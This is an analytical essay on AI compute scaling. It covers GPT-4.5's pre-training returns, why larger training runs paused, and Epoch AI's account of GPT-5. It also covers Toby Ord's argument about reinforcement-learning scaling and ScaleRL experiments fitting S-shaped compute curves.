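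OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had lowered expectations in advance. Quartz quoted him calling the model "giant" and "expensive" and warning that it "won't crush benchmarks". He also said that OpenAI had run out of GPUs, the chips that run the models, and so could not offer GPT-4.5 to all its paying customers at once. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* called the model "underwhelming", at least in appearance. Some users preferred its writing to any other model's. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the AI news site Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and saw this as "a big disaster".

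OpenAI was unsure at launch whether to keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers, and it soon withdrew the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* recommends GPT-4.1 or o3 instead for most uses. Both came out within seven weeks of GPT-4.5, and OpenAI lists each at $2 per million input tokens.

### What ten times the compute should have bought

The original scaling law predicts that ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own codebase was about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At that rate, a model with ten times GPT-4's compute would reach about 0.81. The actual improvement would probably be smaller, because the formula leaves out the part of the loss that no model can remove.

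The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows how much more capable the finished model was. These are Epoch AI's scores, with 90% confidence intervals:

| Model | Released | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 121–130 |
| GPT-4o (updated version) | November 2024 | 129.4 | 125–131 |
| o1 (reasoning) | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141–144 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | January 2025 | 141.5 | 139–143 |
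| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 135–139 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 137.5 | 135–139 |

GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher on the index than GPT-4 and 8 points higher than GPT-4o. Meta's Llama 3.1 models provide a rough standard for comparison. Meta trained all three sizes on about the same amount of text, so their compute is roughly proportional to their number of parameters. The index is 115.4 for the model with 8 billion parameters, 125.5 for 70 billion and 129.0 for 405 billion. For each tenfold increase in compute, that is a gain of about 8 points over the whole range and about 5 points between the two larger models. By this standard, GPT-4.5 improved about as much as we would expect from a tenfold increase, or somewhat more.

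Some of the gain over GPT-4 must have come from two years of better algorithms and data. Between February 2024 and early February 2025, the best non-reasoning model's score rose by 9 points, from Claude 3 Opus to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model built to be fast and cheap. GPT-4.5 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash by only 2 points. Within seven weeks, GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4.5 at a small fraction of the price.

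GPT-4.5 was about four months ahead of Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models, which rose by about 6 points a year and stood at 135.6 on the day of the release. The confidence interval runs from one month behind the trend to seven months ahead. The true lead may be slightly larger, because Epoch AI included GPT-4.5 when it fitted the line. However, GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points higher than GPT-4, which came out 23 and a half months earlier, and that is the ordinary rate of improvement.

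GPT-4.5's lead over the trend may have been larger before its release. If pre-training ended in September 2024, when the trend stood at about 133, an immediate release would have put the model around nine months ahead. That is an upper bound, since every model needs some time for fine-tuning and testing. Anyone who used only OpenAI's non-reasoning models did see something like a jump, because GPT-4.5 scored 8 points higher than the last GPT-4o update, released three months earlier. On the trend, that gain would have taken about 16 months.

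Few people made that comparison, because reasoning models had already moved the frontier. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models stood at 143.8 that day, 6 points above GPT-4.5. o1 scored 13 points more than GPT-4o, which Epoch AI presumes was its base model. Epoch AI also assumes that the RL used between 1% and 30% as much compute as the base model. RL had brought a bigger gain than the new pre-training run for far less compute. o1 also uses more inference compute on each question, but GPT-4.5 was expensive to run too. A model priced like GPT-4o could write 15 tokens for the price of one from GPT-4.5.

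### Why the larger runs paused

Other labs, like OpenAI, held back on training compute. Epoch AI estimates that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. People have offered several explanations, and more than one may be right.

Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reported at the launch that pre-training had "begun to offer diminishing returns". In one sense the returns had always diminished, because the scaling laws require ten times the compute for each further step. OpenAI's later loss figures count against the stronger claim that the curve itself had flattened. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart of those figures from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 as confirmation that pre-training kept improving. Raschka would still like to see the losses plotted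 against training compute, with good reason, because a chart against dates can't separate the effect of larger runs from that of better algorithms.

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, suggests that compute alone brings limited gains. Transformer says the model had more pre-training than any before it, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks xAI "tried to brute force their way to a result" without the algorithmic improvements its rivals had made.

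A shortage of good text is another possible explanation. By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much text, and developers had already used much of the best public writing. In a recorded discussion of the GPT-4.5 run, OpenAI staff said that compute had been the main limit up to GPT-4, but that data had become the limit in some respects with GPT-4.5. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI trained the model partly on text generated by smaller models. Such text can add to the supply, but it's hard to say by how much.

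No single site yet had enough hardware for the next step. Writing for Transformer, You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Such a run could have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and test new training methods. You calls this option "pretty irresponsible". A hundredfold increase in training compute every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. Spreading the increase over three years would still require nearly fivefold annual growth.

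OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres at once because no single cluster was large enough. In the same recorded discussion, its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that the run was at the edge of what their existing system could keep up with, and that the next tenfold increase would need better ways of coping with hardware faults. The team also had to track down a bug that crashed the run only once in hundreds or thousands of steps. Such problems make a run slower and more expensive, but OpenAI finished this one, so engineering problems are a weak explanation on their own.

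The last explanation is that RL offered better returns than more pre-training. Transformer reported that Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pre-training was not dead but would have to wait until the returns from reasoning had slowed to the same log-linear pattern. On this view, developers would return to larger pre-training runs once the easy gains from RL ran out.

### Epoch AI's account of GPT-5

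GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably the first whole-numbered GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the relative returns on compute in pre-training and post-training, which covers everything after pre-training, including RL. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then the methods behind reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

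Epoch AI illustrates the difference with a hypothetical developer that spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Tripling the pre-training budget would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training budget would cost only another $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that with the new methods, the developer could keep post-training at $2 million, cut pre-training to $20 million and get the same overall performance, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. It stresses that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

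This explains why a smaller model could do better, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the same RL to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that a larger model makes every RL experiment slower and more expensive, since the model has to generate all its own attempts. OpenAI also needed more high-quality training tasks, and it was losing ground to Anthropic in coding. It therefore did as much RL as it could on a smaller model in the time available. These are inferences from outside the company, and they concern only the final training run. The total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

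The same reasoning implied that the saving would not last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months. From then on, tripling post-training would cost as much as tripling pre-training. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but added that shortages of text or RL tasks might prevent this.

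### How the forecast turned out

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company said it trained the model in its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's Aidan Clark said more specifically that the company used those chips for pre-training, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (Lü, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

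OpenAI has not given a figure in FLOP, but the hardware leaves little doubt that Epoch AI was right. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reported that the chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell model. Each is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so at the same utilisation, 100,000 of them would match even the highest compute estimate for GPT-4.5 in 66 days. A run of about four months would reach 10²⁷ FLOP, a scale that You had not expected in pre-training until 2027.

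The return of larger runs fits the explanations based on hardware and on the price of RL better than the idea that pre-training could no longer improve models much. It doesn't rule out a data shortage in 2025, which OpenAI may since have eased with generated text or better algorithms. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's pre-training loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then about seven times as fast.

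## From o1 to GPT-5: what more reinforcement learning bought

Around the time of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's reasoning models were improving much faster than its base models. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, then released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues from OpenAI's charts that each further tenfold increase in RL compute brings too little improvement for the compute it uses. On this view, OpenAI could afford the rapid gains only because it had started with almost no RL compute.

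### How much RL the models had

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives scores for o1 and GPT-4o, o1's probable base model. On AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems in one attempt and o1 solved 74.4%. In programming contests, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th. The gain on MMLU was small, from 88.0% to 90.8%, and on some language tasks human testers did not prefer the preview version of o1 to GPT-4o.

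Alongside these scores, OpenAI published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the compute used for RL and the other against the compute used for each answer. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and the points on both charts lie close to a straight line. Accuracy therefore rose smoothly during the RL run, although users saw a gain of 65 percentage points between two releases.

For o3, OpenAI (2025) reported another tenfold increase in both training and inference compute. A chart from the launch video shows o1's AIME accuracy over three orders of magnitude of compute and o3's over one more, but OpenAI did not say what kind of compute it had plotted. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that it was almost certainly RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart already scores about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If that were all the compute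 used to train it, the model could hardly have attempted the exam.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has disclosed much more. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to the company's base model, with no human-written reasoning to imitate. The model earned rewards only for correct answers and for following the required format. Training took 10,400 steps, and at each step the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts. GPT-4.5, without such training, scored 36.7% on the same exam.

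R1-Zero's RL run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the pre-training of the base model at 2.8 million GPU-hours. The RL therefore took about 3.6% as many GPU-hours as the pre-training, close to the 3.75% that Wolfe quotes.

Grok 4, which xAI launched in July 2025, is at the other extreme. A chart in the launch video shows its RL compute as about equal to its pre-training compute, but gives no absolute figures. Ord doubted in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had quite reached that ratio.

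| Model | RL compute | Relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 H100-hours | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 H800-hours | about 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 H800-hours | about 5% |
| o3 | ten times o1's | undisclosed |
| Grok 4 | undisclosed | about 100% |

The amount of RL does not predict how well a model performs. Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1, but Nvidia had first trained it on reasoning generated by R1. This kind of training gives a model part of the benefit of another developer's RL without having to run that RL. Outside estimates of the amount of RL can also be far off. An earlier estimate cited by Epoch AI put R1's RL at about 20% of its pre-training, four times the share that the GPU-hours imply.

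R1-Zero's training curve contains one visible jump. DeepSeek limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and then doubled the limit. Accuracy and response length both rose sharply as soon as the limit changed. The model could now use more tokens per attempt, so the jump reflects extra inference compute as much as extra training.

### An exchange rate between RL and inference

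Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compares the slopes of the two o1 charts. One version of them marks relative compute, and each axis covers a factor of about 100. The derivation runs as follows:

1. With 100 times more inference compute, o1's AIME score rises from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase.
2. With 100 times more RL compute, the score rises from about 33% to about 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.
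3. The RL slope is roughly half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL alone takes twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times more RL.
4. A tenfold increase in RL is therefore worth half an order of magnitude of inference. That is the square root of 10, or about three times as many tokens.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, gained from longer reasoning at almost the same rate on another version of AIME, as did several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI. The o3 chart shows a rise from about 26% to 88% as RL was scaled up by four orders of magnitude, close to what one would extrapolate from the o1 chart.

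Ord's figure of 10,000 is rounded, but the rounding matters little. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, adding 60 points takes a factor of about 4,300, and the o3 chart implies about 7,400. Percentages also understate differences near 0% and 100%. Converting the scores to log-odds to allow for this gives about 11,000 for the o1 chart and about 4,500 for the o3 chart. In each case RL needs between 1.8 and 2 times as many orders of magnitude as inference.

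OpenAI's comparisons between models provide a separate test of Ord's rate. At equal scores, o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1, as expected from a tenfold increase in RL at that rate. GPT-5 needs about a third as many as o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. This second comparison is weaker evidence because OpenAI has not said how much RL went into GPT-5, and Ord infers a tenfold increase from the same pattern that the increase is supposed to explain.

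### How far to trust the slopes

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that Ord's comparison is interesting but finds it hard to draw strong conclusions from a few points on charts with unlabelled axes. Ord used the version with relative labels, which answers part of this complaint. The small number of points is still a problem, and so is the choice of test. OpenAI has published RL training curves only for AIME, as far as Ord knows. AIME has short answers that a program can check, so it suits RL unusually well. The same compute might improve results less on other tasks, or more on tasks where RL has barely begun.

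The inference slope also varies. Ord notes that some combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80% or improve at a different rate, often a slower one. A shallow inference slope would make RL look better by comparison, even if RL had not improved.

The comparison also assumes that OpenAI kept the same base model. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* uses knowledge cutoffs and prices to guess each reasoning model's base model. Its best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and the released o3 on the newer GPT-4.1. If so, some of o3's threefold reduction in tokens came from a better base model, and the extra RL contributed less than Ord assumes. This guess may be wrong, since the same article expected GPT-5 to use GPT-4.5 or a base model of similar size, but Epoch AI later concluded that OpenAI had used a smaller one.

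The o3 that OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024 was a different model from the one it released in April 2025. On ARC-AGI, the demonstrated model used about 100 times as much inference compute as the released one, so its scores can't be attributed to RL alone.

Better RL methods would change the result in the opposite direction. Epoch AI cites a study in which one RL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks, although at much lower compute than OpenAI used. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to economise while RL was a small part of the training bill. If better methods doubled the slope of the o1 curve, ten times as much RL compute would give about the same gain as ten times as much inference compute, instead of three times as much. Ord's rate is therefore best read as a measurement of OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025.

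### From there to a GPT-sized step

Ord then estimates how much more RL compute would match one step in the GPT series, which took about 100 times more pre-training compute. There is no direct measurement, so Ord bases the estimate on inference compute. Ord reads two earlier studies as suggesting that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute, or three orders of magnitude. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so matching one GPT step would take six, a millionfold increase in RL compute.

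The first of the two studies gives a lower rate than Ord uses. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks learned by playing against themselves and searched through possible moves before choosing one. With ten times more training compute, a network could play equally well with about 15 times less compute during the game. At that rate, 100 times more training compute would reduce the compute needed during the game by a factor of about 225, well below Ord's 1,000.

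The training in Hex was itself RL, so scaling up RL tenfold there was worth scaling up inference about fifteenfold. That is five times Ord's figure for language models. Hex is a much simpler problem, and Jones also varied the size of the networks, so language models may not behave the same way. But the result shows that weak returns are not inherent to RL.

Jones also looked for sudden improvements, which might have shown that a network had discovered a key insight, but found none. Individual training runs followed S-shaped curves, but the best performance at each level of compute rose smoothly until play was almost perfect. In the rising part of the curve, a network with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games.

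The second study, Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, dates from 2023, before reasoning models. It estimates that on tasks with sequential reasoning, using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can make up for about 100 times less training compute. Ord's factor of 1,000 is the top of that range. The study is not fully independent of Jones, because its game-playing evidence replicates and extends the Hex experiments. The rate varied by technique and task, and extra inference was most promising where a computer can check many attempts with little compute.

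*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a later paper from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this comparison for language models. On GPQA Diamond, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match the performance another model reached with 111,000. That is about 14 times as many tokens, close to Jones's factor of 15. If the model with less training was also smaller, the difference in inference compute would be less than 14-fold, because smaller models use less compute per token.

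The table below shows how the RL equivalent of one GPT-sized step depends on these choices. The middle column keeps Ord's rate of two orders of magnitude of RL for each order of magnitude of inference. The last column assumes that better methods have doubled the RL slope.

| Inference worth 100 times more training | RL needed at Ord's rate | RL needed with a doubled slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times |
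| 225 times | about 50,000 times | 225 times |
| 100 times | 10,000 times | 100 times |

The headline figure of a million is therefore at the pessimistic end. But even 10,000 times more RL would be far beyond the reach of a developer that already spends as much on RL as on pre-training. Ord's broad conclusion therefore holds if the borrowed rate changes, though it may not hold if RL methods change. In the most favourable case in the table, RL would scale exactly as well as pre-training.

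The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough check. GPT-5 scored 150, about 7 points above o1, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Meta's Llama 3.1 models gained between 5 and 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, so by that standard GPT-5's gain is equivalent to between 8 and 30 times more pre-training. If GPT-5 had 100 times as much RL as o1, as Ord's inference suggests, the chain predicts a gain equivalent to less than 5 times more pre-training. The actual gain was larger, but it also includes the effects of better base models, better algorithms and any change in the length of reasoning.

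An exchange rate of this kind can't describe the first step, from a model with no reasoning training to o1, because that step starts from zero RL and so can't be expressed as a multiple. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* instead estimates how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across the models and benchmarks with enough data, the central estimate was around ten times, with a range from 1 to 100. OpenAI probably got this gain with less than 20% more training compute.

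### What each tenfold increase costs

Ord's cost argument depends only on how large RL is compared with pre-training. If pre-training costs 1 unit and RL costs 0.01, the total is 1.01. A tenfold increase in RL raises the total to 1.10, so the developer pays 9% more. The same calculation at other starting points gives very different bills:

| RL before, as a share of pre-training | RL after | Total training cost before and after | Increase in total |
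|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.01 → 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.10 → 2 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 1,000% | 2 → 11 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 11 → 101 | 9.2 times |

The first two increases together cost less than a second pre-training run. After that, scaling RL costs almost as much as scaling pre-training, and at Ord's rate it yields less improvement. Ord therefore predicted that cheap RL scaling would end after a tenfold or hundredfold increase beyond GPT-5.

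Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had already increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. By Ord's own exchange rate, that increase produced a gain as large as a full GPT generation. Users got all of it in the 14 months after the preview of o1, whereas GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3. Progress was therefore fast in calendar time, even though RL improves models slowly as compute grows.

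xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs. Ord calculates that repeating the millionfold increase from that level would mean replacing each of those GPUs with five data centres of 200,000 GPUs each, then running them on five years of the world's electricity production.

Smaller increases in RL could still make sense after it has caught up with pre-training. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training, half of it on RL. Using ten times as much RL would cost an extra $450 million. By Ord's estimate, letting the model write three times as many tokens would give the same improvement. If the developer spends more than $225 million on running the model, tripling that cost would add more than $450 million, so the extra RL would be cheaper. Ord notes that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them.

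### How much information a score carries

In an earlier essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord offered a possible reason for RL's poor returns. The essay compares how much a model can learn from each token in pre-training and in RL. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. That falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and falls further once it can use the preceding text. Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pre-training.

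As a check, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters, which could store about 30 trillion bits, and that it was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That is again 3 bits per token. The match shows that the model had room for that much information, but not that it learned all of it.

A pass/fail score in RL provides a full bit of information only when the model has a 50% chance of success. At a 10% success rate, the average falls to 0.47 bits. The first version of R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, so Ord assumes attempts of at least 10,000 tokens. That gives less than 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pre-training. For software tasks that take people more than an hour, Ord guesses that an attempt might need a million tokens, which would widen the gap to a factor of about three million.

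These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord stresses that it may learn less. A task can also give partial credit, which carries more than one bit. Even a small amount of information from RL can be very useful. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. At one bit each, its correctness scores contained less than a megabyte in total, yet its AIME accuracy rose by 62 percentage points.

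Using this argument to explain the slopes has another problem. If RL always needed 30,000 times more compute than pre-training to obtain the same information, its curve would be further to the right on a logarithmic chart but just as steep. The curve would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training went on. Ord has accepted this objection and pointed to the growing length of attempts as part of the answer.

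R1-Zero's responses lengthened steadily, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. If performance also rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as it would with responses of constant length. Ord estimates that RL needs three times as many orders of magnitude as pre-training, so longer responses could account for much of the gap but not all of it.

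Ord guesses that RL succeeds despite its inefficiency because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. Pre-training covers every subject people write about, so a larger run improves abilities that nobody set out to train. GPT-3 and GPT-4 surprised even their developers in this way. RL concentrates on the tasks a developer has chosen, so Ord expects fewer such surprises from it.

The evidence on how broadly RL helps is mixed. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of benchmarks and gains of more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. Gains were small in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken, and much larger in mathematics. But benchmarks tend to have clear, easily checked answers, so they over-represent the tasks that suit RL and are a poor test of whether it helps elsewhere.

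### Better reasoning or longer reasoning

Ord measured how much of a reasoning model's gain comes from writing more tokens by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was probably its base model. Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different lengths, then measured how far the older model's score fell below that line. This distance is the gain at equal length, and the rest of the gain came from reasoning for up to 30 times as long.

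| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points |

By this measure, longer reasoning accounted for between 63% and 92% of the improvement. Epoch AI had used the same pair of models and found a roughly even split between training and longer reasoning. It counted the gain with extended thinking switched off as the effect of training. But even in that mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain Epoch AI attributes to training came from longer reasoning. The two estimates also use different units, since Ord divides up percentage points, while Epoch AI first converts scores into equivalent pre-training compute.

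Neither split measures what the older model could have done with the extra tokens, but OpenAI's o1 results give an indication. GPT-4o's score on AIME rose only from 9.3% to 13.4% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. With a single answer to each problem, o1 scored 74.4%. Voting is a crude way to use compute, but the comparison suggests that longer reasoning helps mainly after RL has taught a model how to use it. Crediting most of the gain to inference therefore understates what RL contributed.

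Critics have also made this point against Ord's exchange rate. It is measured where both curves are rising, so it does not show where the inference curve levels off, and RL can raise that ceiling. Epoch AI cites tasks in METR's suite that earlier models could not complete with any amount of inference. Ord agrees that RL makes longer reasoning useful, and considers this its main benefit. But he concludes that RL does not avoid rising running costs, because users must pay for the long reasoning each time they want the better answer.

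At least some of the improvement did not require more computation per answer. OpenAI reported that o3 outperformed o1 at equal cost and speed, and improved further when given more time. That fits Ord's own estimate of a threefold saving in tokens, though a better base model may have contributed.

Once a model has reached a given level through long reasoning, the cost of matching it also falls quickly. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the total cost despite a higher price per token. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, helped by smaller models, shorter reasoning and better chips. At that rate, a threefold increase in running costs is reversed within six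 to eight months and a thirtyfold increase within about two years. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may overstate how good the cheaper models are, since these tend to be less reliable on other tasks.

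## Controlled experiments on reinforcement-learning compute

Ord based his estimates on a few points from charts of models whose training OpenAI has mostly kept secret. Other researchers have since run experiments on smaller models, changing one part of the training at a time and publishing the results. The largest set is in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025). They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and named the resulting method ScaleRL.

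Before RL began, the model was trained on worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. At each RL step, it generated 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. A typical run used 80 GPUs, 64 to generate attempts and 16 to update the model. Every 100 steps, Khatri and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection.

### An S-shaped curve

They fitted the same formula to each run:

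R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

- R(C) is the average pass rate on the held-back problems after C GPU-hours of RL.
- R₀ is the pass rate before RL.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited RL compute.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, A − R₀.
- B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that midpoint.

With B = 1, the share of the total gain made so far is C / (C + Cmid). The table gives this share for successive tenfold increases in compute, both for B = 1 and for B = 1.92, the value in the standard ScaleRL run.

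| RL compute | Share of total gain (B = 1) | Added by the last tenfold increase | Share of total gain (B = 1.92) | Added by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 × Cmid | 1% | | under 0.1% | |
| 0.1 × Cmid | 9% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Cmid | 50% | 41% | 50% | 49% |
| 10 × Cmid | 91% | 41% | 99% | 49% |
| 100 × Cmid | 99% | 8% | nearly 100% | 1% |

Even with B = 1, a tenfold increase in RL compute may produce 41% of the method's total possible gain or only 8%, depending on how much compute the developer started with. The same curve would therefore look like a jump to someone who saw only the larger gain and like a plateau to someone who saw only the smaller one. The straight lines on OpenAI's o1 charts could be the middle part of such a curve.

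The slow start at the bottom of the curve is the least tested part. Khatri and colleagues left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most fits because early results often strayed from the curve. The pass rate rose quickly during that period, which covered the training problems roughly once.

### Predicting the second half of a run

For the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5% and B = 1.70, and the later results followed it closely. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, did much worse, predicting a ceiling of 100% from the same points. When the researchers left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%.

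This test is weaker than it sounds. The midpoint of the fitted curve is 10,909 GPU-hours, so the model had made about 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and about 98% by the end. The second half of the run could add three percentage points at most. The shorter runs have the same weakness, because Khatri and colleagues fitted those up to 8,000 GPU-hours and predicted the results up to 16,000, and the standard curve is already 90% of the way up at 8,000. These tests show that a run which has started to level off will keep levelling off as predicted, but not that anyone could forecast the steep part of the curve from the results before it.

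The fitted data also cover less than two orders of magnitude of compute, compared with eight for the early pre-training laws.

### Raising the ceiling or climbing faster

Fitting a curve to every run let Khatri and colleagues separate changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only help the model reach it sooner. These are some of their fits:

| Run | Ceiling A | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
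| Standard ScaleRL | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Longer attempts (up to 32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger batches (2,048 attempts per step) | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Three repeats of the standard run had performance ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences under 0.02 as noise. The larger model had the highest ceiling, and it outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much RL compute.

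One of the largest effects came from correcting rounding errors. One program generates attempts and another updates the model, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update depends on the ratio between these probabilities, so small errors distort it. In an early version of the method, computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer that found such a fix would get a better model for the same compute, and outsiders would see a gain they could not have predicted from compute trends.

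The choice of loss function, the formula that turns scores into updates, also raised the ceiling. Other choices, including how to normalise scores within a batch and whether to penalise long answers, mainly affected speed. A system that sends each update to the generating GPUs immediately, even mid-answer, also mainly affected speed, because it leaves less hardware idle.

This division is only approximate. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, most ceilings stayed within the margin of error. In that recipe, the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped the larger one. Some components evidently protect against the same problem, so the effect of each depends on which others are present.

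Early results can also favor the run with the lower ceiling. On the fitted curves, the standard run has made half of its total gain after 2,542 GPU-hours, while the run with longer attempts has made about 6% of its own. A developer that compared them at that point would probably drop the longer attempts, even though they lead to the higher ceiling. Some runs never reach a plateau. The original baseline became unstable beyond about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the attempts were reaching the length limit.

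### Straight lines and where they stop

Most published RL runs end well before the plateau, and an S-curve looks almost straight near its midpoint on a logarithmic compute axis. Several groups therefore fit a straight line, on which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) derive this line as an approximation to Khatri and colleagues' formula.

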